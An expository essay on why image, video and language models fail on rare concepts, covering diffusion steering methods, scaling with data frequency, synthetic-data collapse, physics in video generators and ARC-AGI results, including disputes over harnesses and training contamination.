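If a familiar picture takes over during the early steps of generation, it may help to start from a different familiar picture that already has the unusual feature. *Rare-to-Frequent* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a method called R2F.

The researchers first asked Stable Diffusion 3.0 for flower-patterned animals. The results were worse for animals that were rarer in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images. The researchers then used the prompt "flower-patterned bear", which Stable Diffusion easily draws as a stuffed toy, for the first few steps of generation before switching to the animal they wanted. This greatly improved the results for rare animals.

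Park and colleagues explain the improvement with a simplified model in which two numbers describe each picture, one for its attribute (how furry) and one for its subject (which animal). Correct pictures of a furry frog form a bell curve centred on (0, 0) with a spread of 1 in both directions. The network was trained on few pictures of furry frogs, so its estimate for them has a spread of 20 in furriness. Its estimate for furry dogs is accurate, with a spread of 1, but is centred 10 units away because the subject is different.

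Suppose the program now blends the two denoising directions, giving the frog a weight of 0.8 and the dog 0.2. In furriness, the precision (one divided by the squared spread) becomes 0.8/400 + 0.2/1 = 0.202, which means a spread of about 2.2. The centre moves 2 units towards the dog. The picture is therefore slightly less like a frog but much more reliably furry. By the 2-Wasserstein distance, the measure Park and colleagues use, the blend is about 2.3 units from the correct distribution, compared with 19 for the original estimate.

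This model's estimate for furry frogs is vague but has the right centre, whereas generators are usually criticised for pulling the picture towards an ordinary smooth frog. The model shows why a hint helps when data are scarce, but it leaves out this important pull towards the default.

In R2F, a language model reads the prompt and looks for rare combinations. For each one, it proposes a common substitute, such as "a hairy animal" for "a hairy frog", and rates from 1 to 5 how much fine detail the feature needs. The generator then alternates between the common and the rare prompt, one step each, before finishing with the original prompt alone. The alternation lasts for the first 10% of the steps at a rating of 1, which suits an unusual overall shape, and for the first 80% at a rating of 5, which suits fine texture.

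Several methods from 2026 try to improve on this. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, object that the language model may give different ratings for the same prompt on different occasions. Their method instead monitors how strongly the picture attends to each word and moves on from the common prompt when this attention has settled. It also compares the numerical summaries of the two prompts, c_f for the frequent one and c_r for the rare one, and isolates what only the rare one contains:

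$$\Delta_r=c_r-\frac{c_f\cdot c_r}{\lVert c_f\rVert^2}\,c_f$$

If c_f is (1, 0) and c_r is (0.8, 0.6), the result is (0, 0.6), which drops the part shared with "a hairy animal" and keeps the part that distinguishes a hairy frog.

RADIANCE uses feedback to balance an object and an attribute as the picture forms. The generator first draws separate reference pictures of the two, for example a dolphin and something thorny. At every step, CLIP compares the emerging picture with both. If the thorns are fading, the program strengthens the influence of the thorny reference and gives the dolphin reference a negative weight. It does the reverse if the dolphin is losing its shape. Ni and colleagues introduced this because R2F can exaggerate the attribute, producing a spiky creature that no longer resembles a dolphin.

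CI-Diff, the method of Jiang and colleagues, adds a term to ordinary guidance:

$$s\left[\epsilon(z_t,\text{"a hairy octopus"})-\epsilon(z_t,\text{"an octopus"})\right]$$

Subtracting the plain octopus leaves the direction that makes an octopus hairy, and s sets how much to exaggerate it. The average score was best at s = 5, but at s = 9 the octopus became blurred. To preserve the object's shape, CI-Diff also supplies the outline of an ordinary reference picture, except at the very beginning and end of the process.

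All these studies used RareBench, Park and colleagues' collection of 320 unusual prompts in eight categories, and had a language model score the pictures out of 100. The CI-Diff figures here are averages over the eight categories.

| New method | Base model | Base model alone | With R2F | With the new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADAPT | Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 61.5 | 75.7 | 83.1 |
| RADIANCE | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 75.9 | 81.7 | 84.7 |
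| CI-Diff | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 79.1 | not reported | 88.4 |

The last column doesn't reliably rank the methods, because the base model's score evidently varies with the set-up. Jiang and colleagues also ran R2F on Stable Diffusion 3.0, where it scored 75.1, almost the same as in Lee and colleagues' comparison. But the base model alone scored 73.6 in Jiang and colleagues' test and 61.5 in Lee and colleagues', so R2F's advantage shrank from 14 points to 1.5. Most of R2F's reported benefit thus depends on how badly the unassisted model did. Stable Diffusion 3.5 without R2F also did about as well as 3.0 with it, so a better base model can achieve as much as steering an older one.

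These methods improved relations less consistently than attributes. In the RareBench category closest to a horse riding an astronaut, ADAPT raised the score from 51.2 to 75.0. RADIANCE reached 63.1, slightly below R2F's 64.4 on the same base model, and CI-Diff gained only 2.5 points. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that RADIANCE leaves spatial arrangement largely to the base model.

### Was the ability there all along?

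None of these methods retrains the generator. If steering alone produces the right picture, the network must already have been able to generate it, and its default behaviour must have prevented this. In *Generating Images of Rare Concepts Using Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2024) obtained correct pictures of rare subjects by changing only the starting noise, which they chose using a few reference pictures. *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) reports that moving gradually between frequent and rare prompts improved results on several generators.

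The inference is most convincing for the flower-patterned animals, because the hint was about a bear and the network had to supply the rare animal itself and fit the pattern to it. *DCR* provides a different kind of evidence. It estimates the direction in which the picture is drifting towards the common alternative and removes that part of the guidance. If this is enough to produce snow on the beach, the drift was probably what had prevented it.

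When Jiang and colleagues replaced "an octopus" in their extra term with an empty prompt, the scores still beat the base model's. But with an empty prompt, the extra term only increases the ordinary guidance strength by s. Some of CI-Diff's benefit may therefore come from following the whole prompt more strongly, or from the outlines. The plain subject worked best, so removing the default apparently helped too.

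A success found by searching through starting noise is also weaker evidence of a generator's ability than it seems. If a generator draws a rare subject correctly 5% of the time, 50 attempts will include at least one success 92% of the time. The ability is real, but choosing the best result hides how unreliable it is. Some steering methods also rely on models outside the generator. R2F uses a language model to identify common things that are hairy, and RADIANCE uses an add-on network that accepts pictures as prompts.

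### Judges with the same habits

RareBench scores depend on a vision model, and such models often report what is usual instead of what a picture shows. The model could reject a correct picture of a five-legged dog because it miscounts the legs as four.

A judge could also approve a picture that it should reject. Hayes and colleagues found that judges were more likely to approve a picture when they had the original prompt. Judges often overlooked distorted human bodies, and sometimes dismissed them as optical illusions. Hayes and colleagues therefore had one model write neutral questions, such as "How many dogs are in this image?", and a second model answer them without seeing the prompt.

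This system's judgements matched people's on 67.4% of pictures, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore, an earlier automatic measure that includes the prompt. Both figures are low for a yes-or-no judgement. For surreal scenes, the new system's judgements matched people's less than half the time, although these scenes are also harder for people to judge objectively.

Errors like these can distort comparisons. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct pictures and 50% of incorrect ones. A generator that succeeds half the time scores 70%, and one that succeeds 70% of the time scores 78%, so a real difference of 20 points shrinks to 8. If the judge's error rates differ between methods, the ranking could also be wrong. Human ratings are a useful check. In Jiang and colleagues' user study, CI-Diff averaged 90.9 over the eight RareBench categories and Stable Diffusion 3.5 averaged 78.1, which supports the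 improvement that the automatic judge found.

### New pictures from old patches

Steering experiments show that generators can draw things they were hardly trained on, but they don't explain how. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) examines why real diffusion models make new pictures, even though a network that predicted the noise perfectly for a finite training set would only reproduce the training pictures. Something must therefore prevent real models from reaching that perfect solution.

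Kamb and Ganguli identify two restrictions. Locality means that the prediction for each point depends only on a small patch around it. Equivariance means that the network applies the same rule wherever the patch lies. Each patch can then come to resemble a patch from a different training picture, as long as it fits its neighbours. The result is a new picture, a mosaic of patches that resemble those in the training set. With 1,000 training pictures and 16 patches per picture, there would be up to 1,000^16 = 10^48 mosaics even if each patch kept its place, though most would have mismatched edges.

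The theory is unusually easy to test because it predicts individual pictures. After adjusting one setting, Kamb and Ganguli could calculate what trained networks would produce from given noise. On four standard image sets, the calculated pictures accounted for 94 to 96% of the variation in the pictures the networks actually produced (median r²).

A small patch of a picture can show a dog's paw but not how many legs the dog has. A generator that worked only with patches should therefore draw too many or too few legs by accident and have no way to draw five on request. It would also struggle to draw a horse riding an astronaut, because the training pictures contain horses and astronauts but few or no patches in which a horse's legs straddle a spacesuit.

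A purely local generator would not reliably default to four legs either, since that also requires information about the whole dog. The default and the ability to override it must both come from parts of the network that connect distant regions of the image. Kamb and Ganguli's results cover networks built only from convolutions, which work locally. Current text-guided generators also use attention, which links every part of the picture to every other part and to the prompt, so the theory probably explains their textures and small details better than their compositions.

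### Physical laws in video

Realistic videos must follow physical rules, some of which are easy to state exactly. For example, a ball that nothing pushes or slows keeps its speed, whatever that speed is. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video generators learn such rules or copy similar training examples.

The researchers trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos of simple shapes, so that no web video could affect the result. One set of videos showed a ball rolling at constant speed, another showed two balls colliding, and the third showed a ball falling along a curve. Each model received the first three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. They then measured the balls' speed in the generated frames and compared it with the correct speed.

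For rolling balls within the training range of speeds and sizes, the largest model in the main comparison had an average error of 0.012 after training on 3 million videos. This was close to perfect, since the measuring procedure alone produced an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as large, and a still larger model did no better. More data didn't reliably help either. A medium-sized model's error outside the range was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

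The mistakes suggest that the models were imitating the closest training examples. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model could make a slow ball turn round after the first few frames. When a video began with a red square, a model trained on videos of red balls and blue squares could turn it into a ball. Kang and colleagues compared features in pairs and found that the models prioritised colour, then size, then speed, then shape.

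A model can fit its training data and still fail in this way. Videos of fast balls fit the rule "keep the same speed", but they also fit "keep the same speed, and never go slower than the slowest ball in training". Which rule the model learns therefore depends on the network's inductive biases, which evidently didn't favour the simpler law here.

Video models did much better on new combinations of objects. Kang and colleagues used eight types of object, such as balls, bars and jars, and put four in each video. They kept 10 of the 70 possible combinations for testing. When a model was trained on 600,000 videos from six combinations, people judged 67% of its test videos physically implausible. With 6 million training videos from 60 combinations, the figure fell to 10%.

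The six combinations already included every possible pair of objects, so covering every pair was not enough at that scale. This weakens the case that a training set only needs to cover parts and pairs. But the number of videos and the number of combinations rose together, so we can't tell which caused the improvement.

Kang and colleagues' models had at most 456 million parameters and were trained on tiny, artificial worlds, so later commercial systems could behave differently. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3 generated videos of a basketball bouncing downstairs in a way consistent with gravity and momentum. This is progress in realism, but bouncing balls are common in ordinary video, so a model could produce such a clip without having learned a general law.

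*WorldModelBench* (2025) checks generated videos more systematically. A video earns one point for each of five rules it obeys: objects don't start moving without a force, objects don't change shape or mass for no reason, objects don't pass through each other, objects don't float, and liquids flow naturally. These checks catch obvious errors, but a model could still score highly on everyday scenes through good imitation. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current generators reproduce patterns that accompany physical behaviour but "do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints".

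Text prompts can also make it unclear what a model has learned. As *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, a model that generates a falling apple may have learned how apples move or may simply be following a prompt that mentions falling. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying only frames. The same approach could work for large commercial models if the opening frames showed unusual motion. For example, a ball dropped from a height of one metre takes about 0.45 seconds to land on Earth and 1.1 seconds on the Moon. Given only the first few frames of a ball falling under lunar gravity, a model that extrapolates from them should continue the slow fall, while one that relies on familiar videos should make the ball fall too fast.

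## What more data repairs and what it does not

A video generator that makes a ball fall too fast on the Moon may have been trained on too few videos of lunar gravity. Its developers could collect more video of every kind, add clips of this case, or use another model to generate some. They could also leave the training data alone and give the model more time or better tools when it generates a video.

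### More of the same data

How much a bigger training set helps with a rare subject depends on how performance changes with the number of examples. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured this for 10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests, mostly objects such as "goldfish" but also scenes and activities, and counted how often each occurred in five training sets.

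A training picture counted as an example of a concept only if its caption contained the word and an automatic tagging program also detected the concept in the picture. Captions alone would have been unreliable, because 5 to 36% of pictures, depending on the training set, had no concept in common with their captions.

When the researchers compared these counts with the models' performance, they found a log-linear relation:

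$$\text{performance} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

Here f is the number of examples of a concept, and a and b are constants that differ between models and tests. Each tenfold increase in f adds the same number of points. Suppose a model recognises a bird 40% of the time after training on 1,000 pictures of it and 50% of the time after 10,000. It would need 100,000 pictures to reach 60% and a million to reach 70%.

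The main measure for the image generators was an automatic score of how attractive the pictures looked, so an attractive picture of the wrong bird could score well. However, the researchers report similar trends for human ratings and for measures of how well a picture matches its prompt.

Models might do better on common concepts only because a training set with many pictures of a concept is likely to include some that closely resemble the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a training set of 200 million. Performance fell substantially but was still better on more common concepts. The same relation with frequency held for models trained entirely on artificial pictures.

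More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the training sets. The sets also had similar gaps, with correlations between their concept frequencies ranging from 0.63 to 0.97. Another web collection would therefore mostly add more of what the others already contain.

The researchers then built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They tested 40 versions of CLIP on 130,000 pictures. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. But among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as the models improved. This result is more favourable to the coverage argument than the paper's title suggests.

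The log-linear relation describes differences between concepts, not what happens to one concept as developers add pictures of it. Wormsnakes may be hard to recognise because they look like other small brown snakes. The tagging program may also miss rare things, which would make them seem rarer than they are. So we can't be sure that ten times as many wormsnake pictures would produce the gain that the formula predicts.

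*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) comes closer to answering this because it changed the training data. It trained a CLIP-type model more often on pictures of rare concepts. The model did better on those concepts than a comparison model trained on twice as many samples, with almost no loss on common ones. The balance of a training set can therefore matter more than its size. The study also found that the log-linear relation holds only loosely, since some very common concepts had low accuracy.

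*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports on language models trained from scratch on four text collections. The models scored higher on standard tests when the word frequencies in their training text more closely matched those in the tests.

All this would be discouraging if every combination of familiar things needed its own examples. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, found that it doesn't. They selected test pictures whose objects all occurred in the training data but, by their count, never together. Given a caption, CLIP found the right picture about as often as it did for familiar combinations. They could predict its success from the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies:

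$$f_{\text{avg}}=\left(f_1 f_2\cdots f_n\right)^{1/n}$$

If a training set has a million pictures of kettles and 100 of ocarinas, the geometric mean of the two counts, used here for a picture containing both, is 10,000. Adding 900 ocarina pictures would raise this mean as much as adding nine million kettle pictures. Rare objects are therefore the bottleneck, but adding them also raises the mean with the fewest new pictures.

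This is good evidence that training data only need to cover the parts of a scene, though some of the combinations may not have been new. Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object as present only if the caption mentioned it, so they could have missed a photograph of a kitchen with an ocarina in the background. The task was also fairly easy, because a model can find a picture of a dog and a surfboard by recognising each object separately. The researchers expect less predictable results when a model has to work out which attribute belongs to which object.

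More of the same data would also not weaken the reason for answering "four" for the five-legged dog. If a developer collects ten times as much of the web, the numbers of five-legged and four-legged dogs both grow tenfold, so the odds that a dog has four legs stay the same. A larger dataset could still help the model count better, as could a larger model, judging by most of the model families in CounterCount.

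### Data aimed at a failure

A developer can make correct answers more likely by adding the failed cases to the training data. If the data include a picture of a five-legged dog with the answer "five", the loss on that example stays high while the model answers "four". Training lowers the loss by whatever change to the network is easiest. The network might store that picture, learn to add one whenever a dog looks edited, or learn to count legs. Any of these would correct the answer for that picture, but only counting would also help with a seven-legged beetle.

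Earlier experiments suggest that more data may not help far beyond the cases it covers. In Feldman and Zhang's experiments, memorised photographs helped the networks almost only with very similar photographs. With more training videos, Kang and colleagues' generators improved on new combinations of shapes, but not reliably on balls moving more slowly than those in training. More data seems to help more with new arrangements of familiar parts than with values outside the training range.

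Training on data chosen to match a test can still make some results worse. *ViLU* (2025) presents a program that predicts when an image classifier will make a mistake. It compares a version trained on general web pictures with one trained on the training sets of the 12 collections used for testing. The second version had a lower error rate on average (63.1% compared with 68.6%), but a higher one on pictures of pets (72.1% compared with 58.1%). These rates measure the program's predictions rather than the classifier's own accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about repairing failures.

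A better experiment would train a model on five-legged dogs and then test it on increasingly different cases: new pictures of five-legged dogs, five-legged horses, three-legged dogs, seven-legged beetles, and clocks with thirteen numerals. The test should also include ordinary dogs, in case the model has merely switched from "four" to "five". If the improvement extends no further than five-legged horses, the added data has fixed little more than the model's performance on the original test.

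The blogger shash42 makes an argument that depends on how far such repairs spread. In shash42's view, developers no longer need a test's questions to train for it. They only need a description of the kind of question, because they can pay people to write similar ones or have a model adapt existing material. According to the post, this explains "benchmaxxing", the practice of driving up scores on particular tests. But the number of kinds of task that people can describe multiplies with each respect in which requests can differ. If requests differed in 20 respects, with three possibilities for each, there would be about 3.5 billion kinds, and a company that covered 1,000 kinds a day would need more than 9,000 years. People also find new uses for each more capable model, so the tasks that developers need to cover keep changing.

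This number matters only if most kinds need their own repair. Wiedemer and colleagues' results suggest that many don't, and shash42 agrees that models often cope with unfamiliar coding requests that combine familiar ones. The argument is strongest for requests that aren't combinations of ones the developer has covered.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a similar account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that developers could use all the text they had in the first stage of training, but that the later stage, reinforcement learning, requires more choices. The model attempts a task, a program grades the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely, so somebody has to decide which tasks to build. Sutskever suspects that developers take inspiration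 from the tests they want their models to do well on at release. If models also generalise poorly, this could explain why they pass very hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

Sutskever compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He and Patel agree that the second will have the better career. This doesn't show that heavy practice harms judgement, because the second student probably started with more talent, which Sutskever calls the "it" factor. He is well placed to hear how companies choose their training tasks, but his account of that is also partly hearsay.

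### Data from another model

When real examples are hard to find, a developer might have a model generate them. Dohmatob and colleagues explain what can go wrong. They return to Hutter's lookup table, which stores its training examples and fails on anything new, and train it on a generator's output. Suppose the generator produces only the k most common kinds of input. After T generated examples, the error on real inputs is approximately

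$$E \approx T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}+k^{-(\beta-1)}$$

where β is the exponent of Zipf's law, written b earlier. The first term shrinks as the training set grows. The second is the share of real inputs that belong to kinds the generator never produces, and no amount of its output can reduce it.

With β = 1.5 and k = 10,000, the second term is 1%. Leaving out constant factors, the formula gives these errors:

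| Training examples | Error with real data | Error with generated data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10% | 11% |
| 1 million | 1% | 2% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 1.01% |

A generator trained on T₀ real examples loses the tail even if nobody cuts it off deliberately, because it learns only the kinds that occurred among those examples, roughly the first T₀^(1/β). For a million examples this is 10,000 kinds, as in the table. Training on the generator's output can therefore never bring the error below about 1%, the same error that training on the million real examples would give. Each further round in which a model learns only from the previous model's output adds about one percentage point, so the error after five such rounds would be about 6%.

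The settings used to generate text can make this worse. Lowering the temperature makes a model favour its most likely outputs more strongly. Going from 1 to 0.75 would change an exponent of 1.5 to 2, which makes rare kinds even rarer. Reducing the error to a tenth would then take 10,000 times as much data instead of 1,000 times.

Dohmatob and colleagues found the predicted slowdown in Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and in a small transformer that calculated the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The small transformer learned rarer and rarer answers in sudden bursts when it trained on correct examples, but some of these bursts didn't happen when it trained on another model's output.

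Adding real data helps mainly because they include the rare kinds that the generated data lack. If a share π of the examples is real, the error levels off until the training set reaches about k^β/π examples, then starts falling again. In the example above, with 1% real data, the fall resumes at 100 million examples, a million of which are real. From then on, the number of real examples determines the error, and the generated data do no lasting harm to the lookup table.

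Gwern objected to such fears in 2022, two years before Dohmatob and colleagues' paper. *Model Collapse Won't Happen* points out that people choose good pictures to post rather than posting at random. Because recognising a good picture is easier than making one, their choices can teach a later model something the earlier one didn't know. Consistent errors also do little damage, because a model can learn them as a style. If one generator always draws deformed hands, its successor can learn that such hands belong to that generator's pictures and leave them out of others.

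In *Simulating ‘tail Collapse’ in R*, Gwern concedes that variety disappears if each model trains only on the previous model's output, but calls this set-up highly artificial. The essay simulates it by drawing a sample from a bell curve, fitting a new bell curve to the sample, and repeating the process from the new curve. The curve narrows, but much more slowly with large samples. By the standard formula, the average spread after 100 rounds is about 6% of the original with samples of 10, and more than 99% with samples of 10,000.

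This reassures us less about rare kinds. A bell curve is defined by two numbers, which a large sample can estimate quite precisely. But even a very large sample from a long-tailed distribution misses many kinds completely, and fitting the sample more precisely won't add the missing ones. Human selection has a similar limit, because people can only choose from what the generator has produced.

Better-looking pictures may be worse training data. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used 13 image generators released between 2022 and 2025 to produce pictures of 200 kinds of object. They trained classifiers only on these pictures and tested them on real photographs. When the prompts only named the object, classifiers trained on pictures from newer generators tended to be less accurate, although those generators followed prompts better and produced more convincing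 pictures. The researchers attribute this to a narrow range of attractive pictures and to poor fine texture. Detailed prompts based on real photographs improved accuracy, but a developer who has those photographs could train on them directly. Because the classifiers were trained on no real pictures, the results don't show that generated pictures would be harmful when mixed with real ones.

Dohmatob and colleagues' formula is also too pessimistic about generators that, unlike a lookup table, can recombine what they have learned. CounterCount's altered pictures came from such a generator, so generated data can supply category-breaking cases if somebody thinks to ask for them and can tell whether the resulting pictures are right.

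### Rare events on the road

Self-driving cars make this a practical problem, since waiting for enough real accidents to learn from would be slow and dangerous. Suppose a sofa falls off a lorry in front of one of a company's cars once every ten million miles on average. After ten million miles of driving, there is a 37% chance that none of the cars has encountered one. With a simulator, the company could produce 10,000 such scenes in an afternoon, varying the speed, the weather and the type of sofa.

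A simulator built on the laws of motion doesn't have the cut-off that limits a model's output, because its designers can add events that no car has recorded. But they have to think of each event first, so if their list covers half of all rare dangers, even a perfect simulation leaves out the other half. Success in the simulator also doesn't prove success on the road, because simulated sofas may bounce in a way that real ones don't.

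Video generators could provide more realistic scenes, but they might make an unusual event more like a familiar one, much as image generators turn a thorny dolphin into an ordinary one. If a company asks for a lorry rolling backwards down a hill and the generator makes it drive forwards, training on the clip would teach the car the wrong lesson. Someone has to check the clips before they enter the training data.

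The company could test whether the simulated scenes help by training two versions of its system, one with the scenes and one without, and comparing them on recordings of real incidents that the simulator's designers had never seen. Some of these incidents should be of types missing from the designers' list. If the scenes improved results only on the listed types, that would show that simulation fixes only the kinds of failure people anticipate, though this might still prevent many accidents.

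### Looking things up and using tools

Web search is a good remedy for many rare cases and doesn't require changing the training data. A model that can search may find a picture of an otterhound even if its training data had none. Search helps little with the five-legged dog, because looking up dogs' legs will mostly return the information that dogs have four.

A counting tool would help more. Like Moondream-2B's method of marking each object, it would prevent the usual number from influencing the addition, but the model could still fail to mark the fifth leg.

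### Reasoning about new puzzles

More reasoning at answer time had only a small effect on CounterCount's altered pictures. The ARC-AGI tests, a series of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019, give much stronger evidence that such reasoning can make up for missing examples. In the first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official scores come from unpublished puzzles.

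*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiny network called CompressARC that solves 20% of the puzzles in a public ARC-AGI-1 set without any prior training. For each puzzle, it starts from random settings and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone before answering, so its success can't come from training-data coverage.

Large models also gain from extra work on each puzzle. A program from Poetiq, which has a model repeatedly check and revise its solutions, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that generates many solutions and has a model compare the reasoning behind them. It solved 76.1% of the public puzzles used to tune it and 72.9% of unpublished ones, so it had not overfitted the public set by much.

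The same system scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, supposedly without any exposure to that test during its design. But its designers used ARC-AGI-2's training puzzles, which, according to Chollet and colleagues, include 400 from ARC-AGI-1. The underlying models may also have learned from such puzzles. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) does no ARC-specific training of its own and still finds that much of the performance can be reached through the software around a model, but it can't rule out earlier ARC-specific training by the model's developer.

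In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation that runs the tests explains how a company could cover the whole type of puzzle without access to the secret ones. A model invents puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of puzzles, a secret one is likely to resemble something in the training data. The foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Gemini 3, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. This is convincing evidence that the training data included ARC material. It doesn't show how much of the score depended on that material, since public ARC puzzles would be enough to teach a model the colours.

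A correct grid may also overstate how well a model has grasped the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) adds five checks to each puzzle, which include defining the rule, generating a new example and working backwards. On public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with little reasoning allowed, the results were as follows:

| Model | Correct grid | All five checks passed | Expected if the checks were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
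| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

Occasional mistakes can cause a large drop when all five checks must be passed. A person who passed each check 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time if the mistakes were unrelated. The models passed all five more often than they would have if their mistakes were unrelated, which suggests that they grasped some rules well and others poorly. Even so, they produced many correct grids without being able to use the rule reliably in other ways.

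### From grids to games

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to be harder to cover in advance. It uses small games on a screen of 64 by 64 cells instead of static grids. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable objects. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, so the designers check for this. Scores depend on how many moves a player needs compared with people.

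People can solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% when the test appeared in March 2026. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* was reporting 62.7% on unpublished games with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With another harness, the score was 99.9%. The results depend heavily on this choice and on how much the model reasons:

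| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same two features. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra suggest the same effect.

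According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only the lower figure came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That complaint does little to undermine the standard result, and a model can't get the rules of a game it has never played from a better memory.

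Astra's way of playing is also hard to explain as recall of particular games. It wrote short notes on where objects were, what the controls did and what it planned to do. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote a route-finding program for a maze, added rules for fighting guards, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

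Practice on similar games could still account for part of this. An experienced player of puzzle games also needs fewer moves than a beginner, and the human standard came from members of the public whom ARC Prize had not chosen for skill. OpenAI could study the 25 public games, and if shash42 is right, a description of this type of game would have been enough to create thousands more. Without access to Astra's training data, outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

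Wide practice doesn't rule out general ability, because even a model trained on thousands of similar games would have to discover the rules of each new one. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that models can only repeat stored solutions, but much weaker evidence that the same skill extends beyond this type of game. ARC Prize stresses that the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

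The games also leave out what makes a five-legged dog hard. They avoid familiar objects, so no well-known answer can mislead the player. A model could be very good at discovering new rules and still fall back on an old one when a situation looks familiar. Researchers could test this by changing one rule in a published game with a well-known solution, so that a block that used to push other blocks now pulls them. A model that repeats the old solution after seeing the block pull would be making the same mistake as one that says the five-legged dog has four legs.
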